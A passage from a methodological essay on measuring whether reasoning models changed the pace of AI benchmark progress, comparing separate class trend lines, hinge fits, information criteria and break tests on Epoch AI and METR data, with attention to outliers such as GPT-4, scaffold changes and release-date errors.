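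Extending the old class with later ordinary models only partly helps, because companies may keep making them mainly because they are quick and cheap. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below GPT-4.5. If it were treated as the next flagship of the old class, its score would suggest that ordinary models had stopped improving, when OpenAI may have been aiming for something other than a higher score.

### What the label stands for

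The "reasoning" label covers the reinforcement learning, extra computation and written-out working that Epoch AI lists, along with anything else that changed over the same months. Meng and colleagues point out that companies also continued to scale up their models. R switches from 0 to 1 for all of these changes together, so Δ and g measure their combined effect, and a jump of 5 points does not mean that reinforcement learning added 5 points.

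This may be enough for a forecaster, because users get the whole bundle. Someone who wants to know what would happen if companies stopped increasing thinking time needs another design, such as comparing the same model with thinking on and off. The bundle may also affect some benchmarks more than others. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no external tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. However, Epoch could easily have missed a change in the trend, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

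### New models arrive with new agent software

On tasks that take many steps, a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, returns their results and controls when it retries. Scaffolds have changed along with the models. METR (2026) originally built Triframe, one of its two main scaffolds, for o1-preview. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model generates strategic advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. In ReAct, the other main scaffold, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats.

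Meng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the models from that of the software on METR's longest tasks by using only a scaffold that had run models from both before and after September 2024. This left one newer model, which was not a reasoning model.

How much the scaffold software matters is disputed. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on the same benchmark. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds crossed, models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. The sample is small, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Across all 166 runs, the split was 53% for models and 38% for scaffolds, but 93 of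 the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their results could not separate the two effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many more models ran in several scaffolds, the scaffold's share was 8%.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found the opposite ranking in data on 18 models, with scaffolds explaining more of the variation in scores at a given cost than models did. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing scores at a given cost, since a scaffold can save a lot of money without raising the best achievable score much. Bulut's runs also span almost three years of releases, which leaves more room for models to differ.

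Neither analysis measures how much scaffolds improved between the old class and the new, which would bias Δ. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to measure it. Bulut removed version numbers from scaffold names, so his analysis may credit models with gains that came from later versions of a scaffold. His figures make it unlikely that scaffolds explain most of the long-run gain on these benchmarks, but they could easily account for a few points of a jump.

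A change in the evaluation setup can also create a jump directly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default. An analyst who combined old scores for old models with new scores for new ones would find a jump in February 2026 that came from the upgrade rather than the models.

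Running every model in the same scaffold prevents this, though a setup that suits one generation may lower another's scores. METR instead chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of tasks. Its choices do not seem to put recent models at a disadvantage. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, and with GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. But these were all modern scaffolds, so the test does not show how GPT-4 would have done with Triframe.

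### Release dates

A model can have several plausible release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December, and their ECI scores are almost 7 points apart. Attaching the December score to the September date would raise the starting point of the new class from 136.6 to 142.7. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) dates every model by the earlier of its listed release date and its first week of recorded traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

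Errors are larger when a model is updated without a change of name. In the file behind the 17-record series, Epoch AI listed one Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored at 132.3 and dated 24 May 2024. The September 2026 file lists two versions, one from May 2024 scored at 127.2 and one from 24 September 2024 scored at 132.7. The old entry apparently combined the later version's score with a date close to the earlier version's. As a result, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record four months early and kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the series, so progress seemed to speed up before the first reasoning model.

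The newer file dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024, eighty days after the date in METR's data. This error affects only analyses that use all models, because that model narrowly missed setting a record.

To test the effect of such errors, Meng and colleagues randomly moved every release date up to three months earlier or later and repeated their estimate. The extra gain on hard problems stayed between 0.34 and 0.54 logits. Their check covers random errors, which partly cancel. If an analyst dated reasoning models by their previews and older models by their full releases, the errors would all bias the estimate in the same direction. At 14 ECI points a year, dating the whole new class three months too early would add about 3.5 points to Δ.

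## Fitting a separate trend to each class

The most direct way to estimate the level shift Δ and the slope change g is to fit separate straight lines to the frontier series of the old and new classes. The lines don't have to meet, so the fit can show a jump, a change in slope, or both.

### Interrupted time series

Health researchers use almost the same method, which they call an interrupted time series, to evaluate laws and programmes that reach a whole population at once. The standard tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. Extending the trend from the months before the ban gives an estimate of admissions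 had there been no ban. The fitted admission rate after the ban was about 11% below that trend, with a 95% interval from 8% to 14%.

The tutorial's general equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Here Y is the outcome, T is the time since the start of the data, and X is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the intervention, β₂ is the change in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. If X indicates the model class, this is the equation for model classes in different notation, except for one detail about T discussed below.

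The design has well-known weaknesses, and all of them apply to AI benchmark data. Something else may have changed at the same time as the intervention. Italian hospitals had been phasing in a new blood test for coronary events since 2000, which could have altered the number of diagnoses even if smoking had not changed. Reasoning models arrived in the same months as extra computation and heavier reinforcement learning, which could likewise have affected scores. A change in how the data are recorded is just as serious a problem if it coincides with the intervention, and many new benchmarks entered the ECI from 2024 onwards.

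Small samples are another problem. The ECI comparison has only 23 records, while the Italian series has 600 to 1,100 admissions in each of its 59 months, enough to detect a fairly small change. But Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that a longer series isn't always better. If the trend changed substantially in the past, older data give a worse picture of where the outcome was heading just before the intervention.

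Neighbouring observations in a time series also tend to have correlated errors. Ordinary regression treats the errors as independent, so it makes estimates look more certain than they are. In health data, most of the correlation comes from the seasons, which researchers can adjust for, but AI releases have no such cycle to remove.

The tutorial asks researchers to decide, before looking at the outcome, whether they expect a change in level, slope, or both. Choosing the form that fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves and found that separate lines for the two classes predicted best on three of its four measures. Its September analysis applied the same form to a longer version of largely the same data, so it doesn't independently test whether two lines are the right description.

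One remedy is a control series, which shares the outside influences but not the intervention. The five non-reasoning records released after o1-mini can serve as an imperfect control. They come from the same months as the first reasoning models and have scores on the same index, but distillation from reasoning models may have raised some of those scores.

### The September 2026 split

Epoch AI used its ECI scores as of 1 September 2026 to fit a least-squares line to each class's records. The ten non-reasoning records run from GPT-4 (March 2023, 126.2) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025, 137.6). The thirteen reasoning records run from o1-mini (September 2024, 136.6) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026, 162.5). The non-reasoning line rises by 6.4 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.2, which Epoch rounds to 6 and 14.

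On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the trend line for non-reasoning models is at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models is at 137.3. The level shift is the difference, 4.7 points. Non-reasoning models, improving at 6.4 points a year, would have needed about nine months to gain as much.

Epoch publishes the lines but not the three-part split, which takes a few more steps of arithmetic. On 9 June 2026, the date of the last record, the reasoning line reaches 162.0. The rise to explain is therefore the 29.3 points from the old line in September 2024 to the new line 635 days (1.74 years) later:

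- old-trend continuation: 6.4 × 1.74 = 11.1 points
- level shift: 137.3 − 132.6 = 4.7 points
- slope change: (14.2 − 6.4) × 1.74 = 13.5 points

On these figures, the old trend accounts for 38% of the rise, the jump for 16% and the faster pace for 46%.

The 29.3-point jump is the distance between the two fitted lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model before o1-mini, scored 130.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored 32.5 points higher. The other 3.1 points are scatter around the lines, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 2.6 points below the old line's value on 12 September and Claude Fable 5's is 0.5 above the new line. An analyst who starts from the actual scores should report that remainder separately instead of adding it to the jump.

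In the tutorial's equation, β₂ is the gap between the lines when T is zero, not when the intervention begins. The distinction doesn't matter in the smoking example because the slope doesn't change, so the gap is the same on every date. For the ECI, an analyst who counted time from GPT-4's release would get β₂ = −7.0, which looks as if reasoning models began with a large drop. The two lines are the same as before, and β₂ is negative only because the reasoning line is extended back to March 2023, when no reasoning model existed. Counting time from τ, as in g·(t − τ), makes the coefficient equal to the jump.

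### The bootstrap and the prediction interval

Every ECI score is an estimate. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and o1-mini's from 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch AI carries this uncertainty into the trend with a bootstrap, a method that repeats a calculation on many plausible versions of the data. It refits each class's line to each of 500 versions of the ECI scores. The middle 90% of the 500 slopes is the interval for the rate of progress.

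A second calculation gives a range for the next record-setting model instead of for the slope. Even a perfectly known line would not predict a model exactly, because models scatter around it. Epoch therefore gives each of the 500 lines a spread and averages the results:

F(ECI | t) = (1/D) · Σ F_ν((ECI − a_d − b_d·t) / s_d)

F(ECI | t) is the probability that a model released at date t scores at or below a given ECI. D is the number of versions, here 500. Version d has a line with intercept a_d and slope b_d, and s_d is the typical distance of the records from that line. F_ν is the Student t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal curve and so allows for the small number of records. The published band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this average.

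On 12 September 2024, the band for the next non-reasoning record runs from about 127.3 to 137.7. The o1-mini score of 136.6 falls inside it, so no one could have told from its score alone that it was a new kind of model. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, more than 3 points above the top of the band. By 27 February 2025, the two bands no longer overlap, with the old class's band ending at 140.4 and the new class's starting at 140.8. Overlapping bands would not show that the jump is zero, because the bands describe single models, and the classes can differ clearly on average even when individual models overlap.

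The 500 refits cover uncertainty in the scores but not in the choice of models, so GPT-4 is the first point of the old series in every refit. The formula also leaves out the standard correction for estimating the line from so few records. The error from this estimation grows with distance from the middle of the data. The omission is minor for the old line within its own period, but for the reasoning line extended to January 2027, the correction would widen the part of the band that comes from scatter by about a quarter.

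The bootstrap is also limited because the index fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the old class and GPT-5 in the new one. The 20-point gap between them is therefore the same in all 500 versions.

### Removing GPT-4

After GPT-4, no non-reasoning model set a record for 352 days. Nine did so in the following 364 days. The old series is therefore one early point and a cluster of later ones, and the early point has great influence on the slope. The least-squares slope is

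b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ and yᵢ are each record's date and score, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. A record counts in proportion to its distance from the average date, much as a weight at the end of a seesaw counts for more than one near the middle. The average date of the ten records is 9 July 2024. GPT-4 came out 483 days earlier, while the next most distant record, GPT-4.5, is 233 days away. GPT-4 alone supplies 58% of the sum in the denominator.

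Refitting the line without GPT-4 raises the old slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Dropping any other single record changes the slope by less than 0.6. The jump only rises from 4.7 to 4.9 points, because it is measured on 12 September 2024, just 65 days from the average date of the old-class records. If GPT-4's score were ten points lower, the old slope would rise by 4.4 points a year, but the line would be only 0.2 points lower on that day.

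Leaving out GPT-4 makes the old trend steeper, which changes most of the split. The old-trend continuation rises from 11.1 to 18.7 points, and the slope change falls from 13.5 to 6.0. They still add up to 24.7 points because their sum is the rise of the reasoning line over 1.74 years, and GPT-4 doesn't affect that line. More of the gain is therefore attributed to steady progress and less to faster progress, with almost no change in the total. The jump also equals five and a half months of old-trend progress without GPT-4, compared with nearly nine months when it is included.

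This is hard to see from the usual standard errors. The ordinary regression formula puts the slope change at 7.8 points a year with a standard error of 1.3, but removing one model lowers the estimate by 4.4, more than three standard errors. The reason is visible in the residuals, the distances of the records from the line. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the line, the next five records are all below it, and the last four are all above it. Independent errors would seldom fall into such runs. The old class barely improved for a year and then improved quickly, so a single straight line fits neither period well. Without GPT-4, the typical distance from the line falls from 2.0 points to 0.5.

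Fits that leave out the non-reasoning models released after o1-mini show that the jump's stability depends on those models. The table uses the same reasoning line throughout and gives the split to 9 June 2026.

| Non-reasoning records used | Old slope (points a year) | Old-trend continuation | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.4 | 11.1 | 4.7 | 13.5 |
| All except GPT-4 | 10.8 | 18.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
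| Only the five from before o1-mini | 2.3 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| Those five, except GPT-4 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The third row is a strict interrupted time series, which fits the old trend only to data from before the intervention. It gives a jump of 8.1 points. But its old trend line reaches only 129.2 in September 2024, below the 130.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored in June, and the next five non-reasoning records were all well above the line. The overlap between the classes therefore rules out this larger estimate.

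A simpler comparison, with no fitted line, supports a jump of about 5 points. The best reasoning score to date exceeded the best non-reasoning score to date by 5.0 points on average, taken over every day from 12 September 2024 to 27 February 2025. The gap varied between 1.5 and 7.5 points as companies released new models.

### Whether GPT-4 belongs in the series

The argument for keeping GPT-4 is that it qualifies under the rule for choosing records, because it was the best model on release. The year that followed without a better one is part of what happened. Removing GPT-4 after seeing its effect on the trend would let the analyst choose the answer. Epoch AI starts the old trend there because it considers GPT-4 the first genuinely frontier model in the standard ECI data.

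GPT-3.5's score also supports the slower trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis that extended the index back to 2021, scored the March 2022 model at 118.6. Adding it to the ten records gives a slope of 5.9 points a year, and using it in place of GPT-4 gives 6.3. On these figures, the old frontier rose by about 7 points in the first year, almost nothing in the second and 11 in the third. If progress comes in such bursts, a line fitted to only the last year would overstate the usual pace.

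This check is rough because it combines two versions of the index, though GPT-4's score differs by only 0.4 points between them. GPT-3.5's interval is also wide, from 104.3 to 122.2. Extending the steeper line back to March 2022 gives 105.5, which is just inside that interval, so GPT-3.5's score fits the slower trend better but doesn't rule out the faster one.

The case for dropping GPT-4 is that it was unusually far ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls it "a genuine outlier at launch" and reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A trend that begins with an exceptional model starts too high and rises too slowly. The tutorial's advice about old data also supports dropping GPT-4. The most recent year of non-reasoning models may be a better guide to what they would have done next than a period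 when OpenAI had no close rival.

The faster pace also began before reasoning models' output could have influenced it. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, the records rose at about 11 points a year. This fits with the earlier Epoch analysis, which found a change of slope in April 2024 without using class labels. If the old class had already sped up by then, the slope of 6.4 understates its pace just before o1, and part of what the split attributes to reasoning models belongs to the old trend.

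GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Lowering it by one point raises the old slope by 0.44 points a year. With the other scores held fixed, the slope is 8.8 at the low end of the score's 90% interval and 4.7 at the high end. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, a later page on the model, lists the score as 122 instead of 126.2. Using 122 in the September data gives a slope of 8.2, about halfway between the other two estimates.

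That substitution is only an illustration, and a proper test would refit both lines to a complete set of new scores. The same page lists GPT-4 as tied with Qwen2-72B, which scored 125.3 in September, so the update lowered at least one other old model's score by a similar amount. The change may partly come from the index's newer fitting method, which replaced a frequentist one (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

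The release date adds a complication in the other direction. *GPT-4*, a reference page on the model, quotes OpenAI as saying it spent eight months on safety research and other preparation before launch, and dates the model's initial availability to August 2022. Using that date for GPT-4 alone would lower the old slope to about 4.6. But every model exists for some time before release, so changing only GPT-4's date is hard to justify.

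Keeping GPT-4 estimates the old class's average pace over two years, while dropping it estimates the pace in the final year, so neither choice is clearly right. A bootstrap that resamples models instead of scores mixes the two estimates, because it leaves any given model, including GPT-4, out of about 37% of samples. The earlier Epoch analysis used this method, and its 90% interval for the slope before April 2024 is 6 to 11 points a year. That range describes the old trend better than either 6.4 or 10.8 alone.

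The reasoning slope of about 14 points a year doesn't depend on whether the fit includes GPT-4, and dropping o1-mini, the earliest reasoning record, lowers it only to 13.9. A jump of about 5 points is also well supported, provided the fit includes the non-reasoning models from the overlap. Reasoning models improved faster than the old class with or without GPT-4, but excluding it lowers the ratio of the slopes from 2.2 to 1.3. The data therefore support a speed-up much more strongly than they support the claim that the rate of progress more than doubled.

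### Extending the old line past February 2025

The old line has no data after GPT-4.5, but the split runs to June 2026. Of the 11.1 points attributed to the old trend continuing, only 2.9 fall within the period when the old series still had new records. The other 8.2 come from extending the line for 467 days. If GPT-4 is excluded, the extension accounts for 13.8 of 18.7 points. Both extensions assume that the old trend continued after 27 February 2025, the date when Epoch AI ends the old line in its published chart.

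Kimi K2, one of the models without a thinking stage that Epoch's rule leaves out of the old class, scored 140.6 in July 2025. The line fitted with GPT-4 predicts 137.9 for its release date, and the line fitted without GPT-4 predicts 141.3. Kimi K2 is closer to the steeper line, which suggests that ordinary models did not slow to the two-year average straight after GPT-4.5, though one model is not enough to settle this. Adding Kimi K2 to the old series raises the slope from 6.4 to 7.0 with GPT-4 included, and lowers it from 10.8 to 10.4 with GPT-4 excluded.

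The gap between the two lines grows quickly, especially with GPT-4 in the old series.

| Date | Gap with GPT-4 in the old series | Gap without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 17 December 2024 (full o1) | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 27 February 2025 (GPT-4.5) | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 18.2 | 10.9 |

Dating the new class from the full o1 would give a jump of 6.7 points from the same fitted lines, and comparing the classes in June 2026 would give an advantage of 18.2 points. Only the first row gives Δ, because the later rows also include the slope change that has built up since the first row's date. The June 2026 gap is equivalent to a delay of almost three years for the old class if the series includes GPT-4, but only one year if it doesn't.

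## Searching for a break without naming its cause

Fitting a separate line to each class depends on the class labels, some of which are doubtful. A break search looks for the date when the pace of record scores changed, whatever the reason, without using labels. On the ECI, the search finds a date five months before o1, so either something other than reasoning models changed the pace or the method dates the change too early.

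### Fitting a hinge

The usual tool is a hinge fit, which consists of two straight lines that must meet at the breakpoint c:

score = a + b₁·t + (b₂ − b₁)·max(0, t − c)

The score rises by b₁ a year before c, when the last term is zero, and by b₂ a year after c. The equation has no term for a jump in the score.

For any given c, ordinary least squares finds a, b₁ and b₂. To find c, the analyst tries many dates, fits a hinge at each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The analyst leaves out dates near either end of the data, because a line can fit any one or two points perfectly.

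Epoch AI applied this method to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the date range. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with the frontier rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Epoch had originally fitted the second line and then shifted it to meet the first. Correctly fitting both lines together moved the break by one day.

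Repeating the fit on Epoch's published scores shows how much the choice of date matters.

| Date of the bend | Record set that day | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| No bend | – | 237 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 216 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 141 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 138 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 159 |

Any break date from late February to late May 2024 fits almost equally well. With so few records, the best-fitting date tends to fall on the date of one of them, here the release of an updated GPT-4 Turbo, so the exact day means little.

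### AIC and BIC

A hinge can't fit worse than a single line, because a single line is a hinge with b₁ = b₂. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) makes the same point about climate data, noting that splitting a series in two never increases the squared error. A smaller error is therefore not enough to establish a break.

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) deal with this by adding a penalty for each fitted parameter:

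AIC = n·log(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·log(S/n) + k·log(n)

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. AIC estimates how well a fit would predict new data, while BIC approximates how probable each fit is, given the data. With 17 records, BIC adds 2.8 per parameter and AIC adds 2.

The single line has two parameters and the hinge has four, counting the date.

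| Fit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The hinge scores better on both AIC and BIC. Epoch converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. This puts the probability of a break at 85% for someone who started at even odds, and at 59% for someone who started at four to one in favour of steady progress. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the hinge scored better on AIC in 90% of samples and on BIC in about 80%.

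The BIC penalty may be too small. It counts the break date as one parameter, like an ordinary coefficient, but choosing the date from 5,000 candidates gives the fit more freedom. Counting the date as two parameters would raise the hinge's BIC to 49.8, barely better than the single line's.

A low BIC also doesn't mean that the pace changed on a particular day, because two lines will fit even a smooth curve better than one. Epoch did not compare its hinge with smooth exponential growth in this analysis.

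### Testing for a break at an unknown date

The classic significance test for a break, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares the squared error with and without the break:

F = ((S₀ − S₁)/q) / (S₁/(n − k))

S₀ is the error without a break, S₁ is the error with one, q is the number of coefficients the break adds, and k is the total number of coefficients. A large F means the break reduces the error more than would normally happen by chance.

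The standard thresholds for F apply only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. A search calculates F at every date and keeps the largest value, which is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance than the value at a single preselected date. With ten independent dates, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual probability is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

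If there was no break, the break date doesn't exist, so the usual theory for testing a coefficient doesn't apply. The statistician Robert Davies described this problem in 1977 and 1987 and gave an upper bound on the probability of getting such a large maximum by chance. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how the largest F behaves in large samples and published thresholds for it. For one extra coefficient, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to roughly 9.

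In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory to several breaks at unknown dates, with methods for choosing the number of breaks and computing confidence intervals for their dates. Their algorithm lets the line jump at each break. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) notes that the algorithm needs modification if the segments have to meet, as they do in a hinge fit.

Correcting for the search can change whether a break is significant. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested every release date for a break. On their measure of the quality of a model's final result, the F statistic peaked at 7.2 on 11 December 2025. This would have been significant at roughly the 1% level if they had named that date in advance. A bootstrap that accounted for the search gave a p-value of 0.12, so they kept a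 single trend.

Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, which compares how much computing power a model and a human expert need to reach the same score, did show a break, with the doubling time falling from 14 months to 3.0. They also searched for the break date again in each bootstrap sample. They found 11 December 2025 in only 48% of samples, and letting the date vary widened the 95% interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0. Both measures come from the same runs, so whether a break appeared depended on the choice of measure.

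The F statistic for Epoch's hinge is 10.0. If April 2024 had been chosen in advance, the 5% threshold would be 4.6 and the evidence would be strong. Because the date came from a search, Andrews's higher threshold applies, and the hinge only just passes it. His tables also assume a large sample and no steady time trend, and neither assumption holds here. Ho and colleagues' simulations of a similar search often produced false alarms, which is another reason for caution.

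The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. Epoch's 90% bootstrap interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Reasoning models could be the cause, even though the date interval ends 24 days before o1-mini's release on 12 September 2024. Moving the break to that release date raises the squared error only from 138 to 159, which isn't enough to reject the date even at the 10% level.

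### The break in METR's time horizons

Epoch ran the same search on METR's time horizons and found a break in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models much better, but it isn't robust. Repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of METR's record-setting models and refitting the hinge gives a median date in late April 2024, about six months earlier. Half of the dates fall between late February and early May, and the earliest 5% fall in January 2023 or earlier.

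The size of the speed-up also depends on the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the long-run doubling time didn't change, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the estimate of recent progress from 1.8 to 2.2 times the long-run pace, mainly because estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5.

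Errors in the human task times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the doubling times, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check couldn't cover the possible bias that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. In that case, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the trend itself could be wrong.

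A more serious problem is that the scale is uneven. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. METR originally estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 39 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. The frontier was therefore crossing the range where longer tasks were barely harder just when the trend seemed to speed up. Steady growth in ability could have produced at least part of that break.

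Time horizons are a poor guide to recent changes because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. To assess Anthropic, METR used the company's own version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress since that month had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

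Here too, a jump could account for part of the apparent acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and suggested that Mythos, Anthropic's larger model line, brought a substantial jump followed by a moderate speed-up. METR's assessment counts against a jump being the whole explanation, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a new slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well.

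### Why the bend comes before o1

If a new class brings both a jump and a steeper slope, a hinge fit will place the break too early. Its two lines have to meet, so the steeper line can reach the new class's higher scores only if it starts before that class exists.

The size of the error follows from the two class lines. At date t, the new line extended backwards is above the old one by

Δ + (b₂ − b₁)·(t − τ)

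where τ is the date the new class appears and Δ is the jump. Setting this to zero gives the date where the lines cross:

c = τ − Δ/(b₂ − b₁)

The lines fitted to the two model classes in Epoch's September 2026 scores have slopes of 6.4 and 14.2 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them on 12 September 2024. The slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.60 years before that date, in early February 2024.

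A least-squares hinge will bend later than the crossing, because records set between the crossing and τ still lie on the old line. For example, two separate lines fitted to Epoch's 17 records, split at 12 September 2024, have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year and a jump of 4.7 points. These lines cross in October 2023. If the records had the same release dates but their scores lay exactly on the lines, the best-fitting hinge would bend at about the end of March 2024. Epoch's date of 8 April is therefore close to what a jump in September would produce.

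Fitting a hinge can suggest a speed-up that never happened. Suppose the slope stays at 8.8 points a year throughout and the new class adds only a jump of 7.1 points. The formula gives no date, because the lines before and after the jump are parallel and never cross. On the same 17 release dates, however, the best-fitting hinge bends in January 2024, with slopes of about 8.9 points a year before and 13.6 after, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that progress had sped up by about half.

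The other explanation, which the fit without GPT-4 supports, is that ordinary models were already improving faster in the first half of 2024. Companies may have improved their data or begun using more reinforcement learning before they released reasoning models, which write out long working. In that case, the April date is roughly right and reasoning models continued the faster trend.

### Fits that could tell the explanations apart

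The direct test compares the hinge with fits that allow a jump on 12 September 2024. The table gives each fit's BIC, calculated from Epoch's December 2025 scores. BIC values are comparable only within a column.

| Fit | All 17 records | 13 records from GPT-4 on | Same 13, Gemini error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 50.4 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| Hinge, date searched | 47.0 | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| Jump, same slope | 46.7 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
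| Jump and new slope | 46.3 | 19.5 | 11.7 |

On all 17 records, the three fits with a break are practically tied, largely because the four records from before GPT-4 are so scattered that they hide the differences between the fits. Those four records rise by almost 15 points in 97 days and have intervals 18 to 33 points wide. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023.

Starting from GPT-4 makes a jump with no change of slope much less likely, but the hinge and the jump with a new slope remain tied. The hinge no longer gives a useful date, because it fits equally well with a bend anywhere in the long gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

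The last column corrects the date of the Gemini 1.5 Pro score, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the record in June, at 130.0. The old class then seems to improve more slowly just before o1-mini, and the fit with a jump and a new slope beats the hinge by more than 7 BIC points. Most of this evidence for a jump appears only after the date is corrected.

That comparison still depends on GPT-4, which makes the early trend look slow. Using only the 12 corrected records from Claude 3 Opus onward removes that influence. If ordinary models had already reached the new pace and reasoning models added no jump, one straight line should fit all 12. The best line rises by 16.5 points a year and has a BIC of 14.1. A model with a 4.5-point jump and a constant slope of 13.4 points a year has a much better BIC of 6.0. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, with the pace having already picked up by early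 2024 and reasoning models then adding a jump.

The evidence for this combination is limited, because only four of the 12 records come from before o1-mini, and they span 112 days. A hinge that rises 21 points a year until December 2024 and 13 points a year afterward has a BIC of 10.7. It fits less well than the sudden jump, but it can't be ruled out. It would mean that the gain came over most of 2024 instead of all at once.

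Class labels help decide between these possibilities. During the months when companies released both reasoning and ordinary models, the best reasoning model was on average 5 points ahead, which supports a jump specific to the new class. A surge that affected all models equally would have raised ordinary models just as much. A hinge fitted only to non-reasoning records could test whether ordinary models had started improving faster before reasoning models arrived, since that series contains no reasoning models. With the present data, though, the result would again depend on GPT-4, the only record in that series from before February 2024.

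## Regression on all models with release date and class

The ECI record series contains only ten non-reasoning models, so GPT-4 alone can change the estimated trend. A regression on every tested model uses more data, but it tracks the typical release instead of the best one, and what counts as typical depends on which models the researchers chose to test.

### What the coefficients mean

The regression equation is

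score = a + b·t + Δ·R + e

The symbols are the same as before, but b is now the yearly improvement within either class, and Δ is the expected gap between a reasoning model and an ordinary model released on the same day. The error e covers everything else that makes one model better than another, including size.

Comparing model classes without accounting for release date mixes Δ with ordinary progress. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 201 Japanese children's riddles. The 19 reasoning models answered 19% correctly and the 16 non-reasoning models 9%, an odds ratio of 2.29. Newer models also did better, but the main analysis reports that correlation separately, so some of the odds ratio may reflect the reasoning models' later release dates.

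The equation has no slope change g, so both classes must improve at the same rate. If their true slopes differ, the fitted Δ is the distance between the two separate class lines on one particular date:

t* = w_old·t̄_new + w_new·t̄_old

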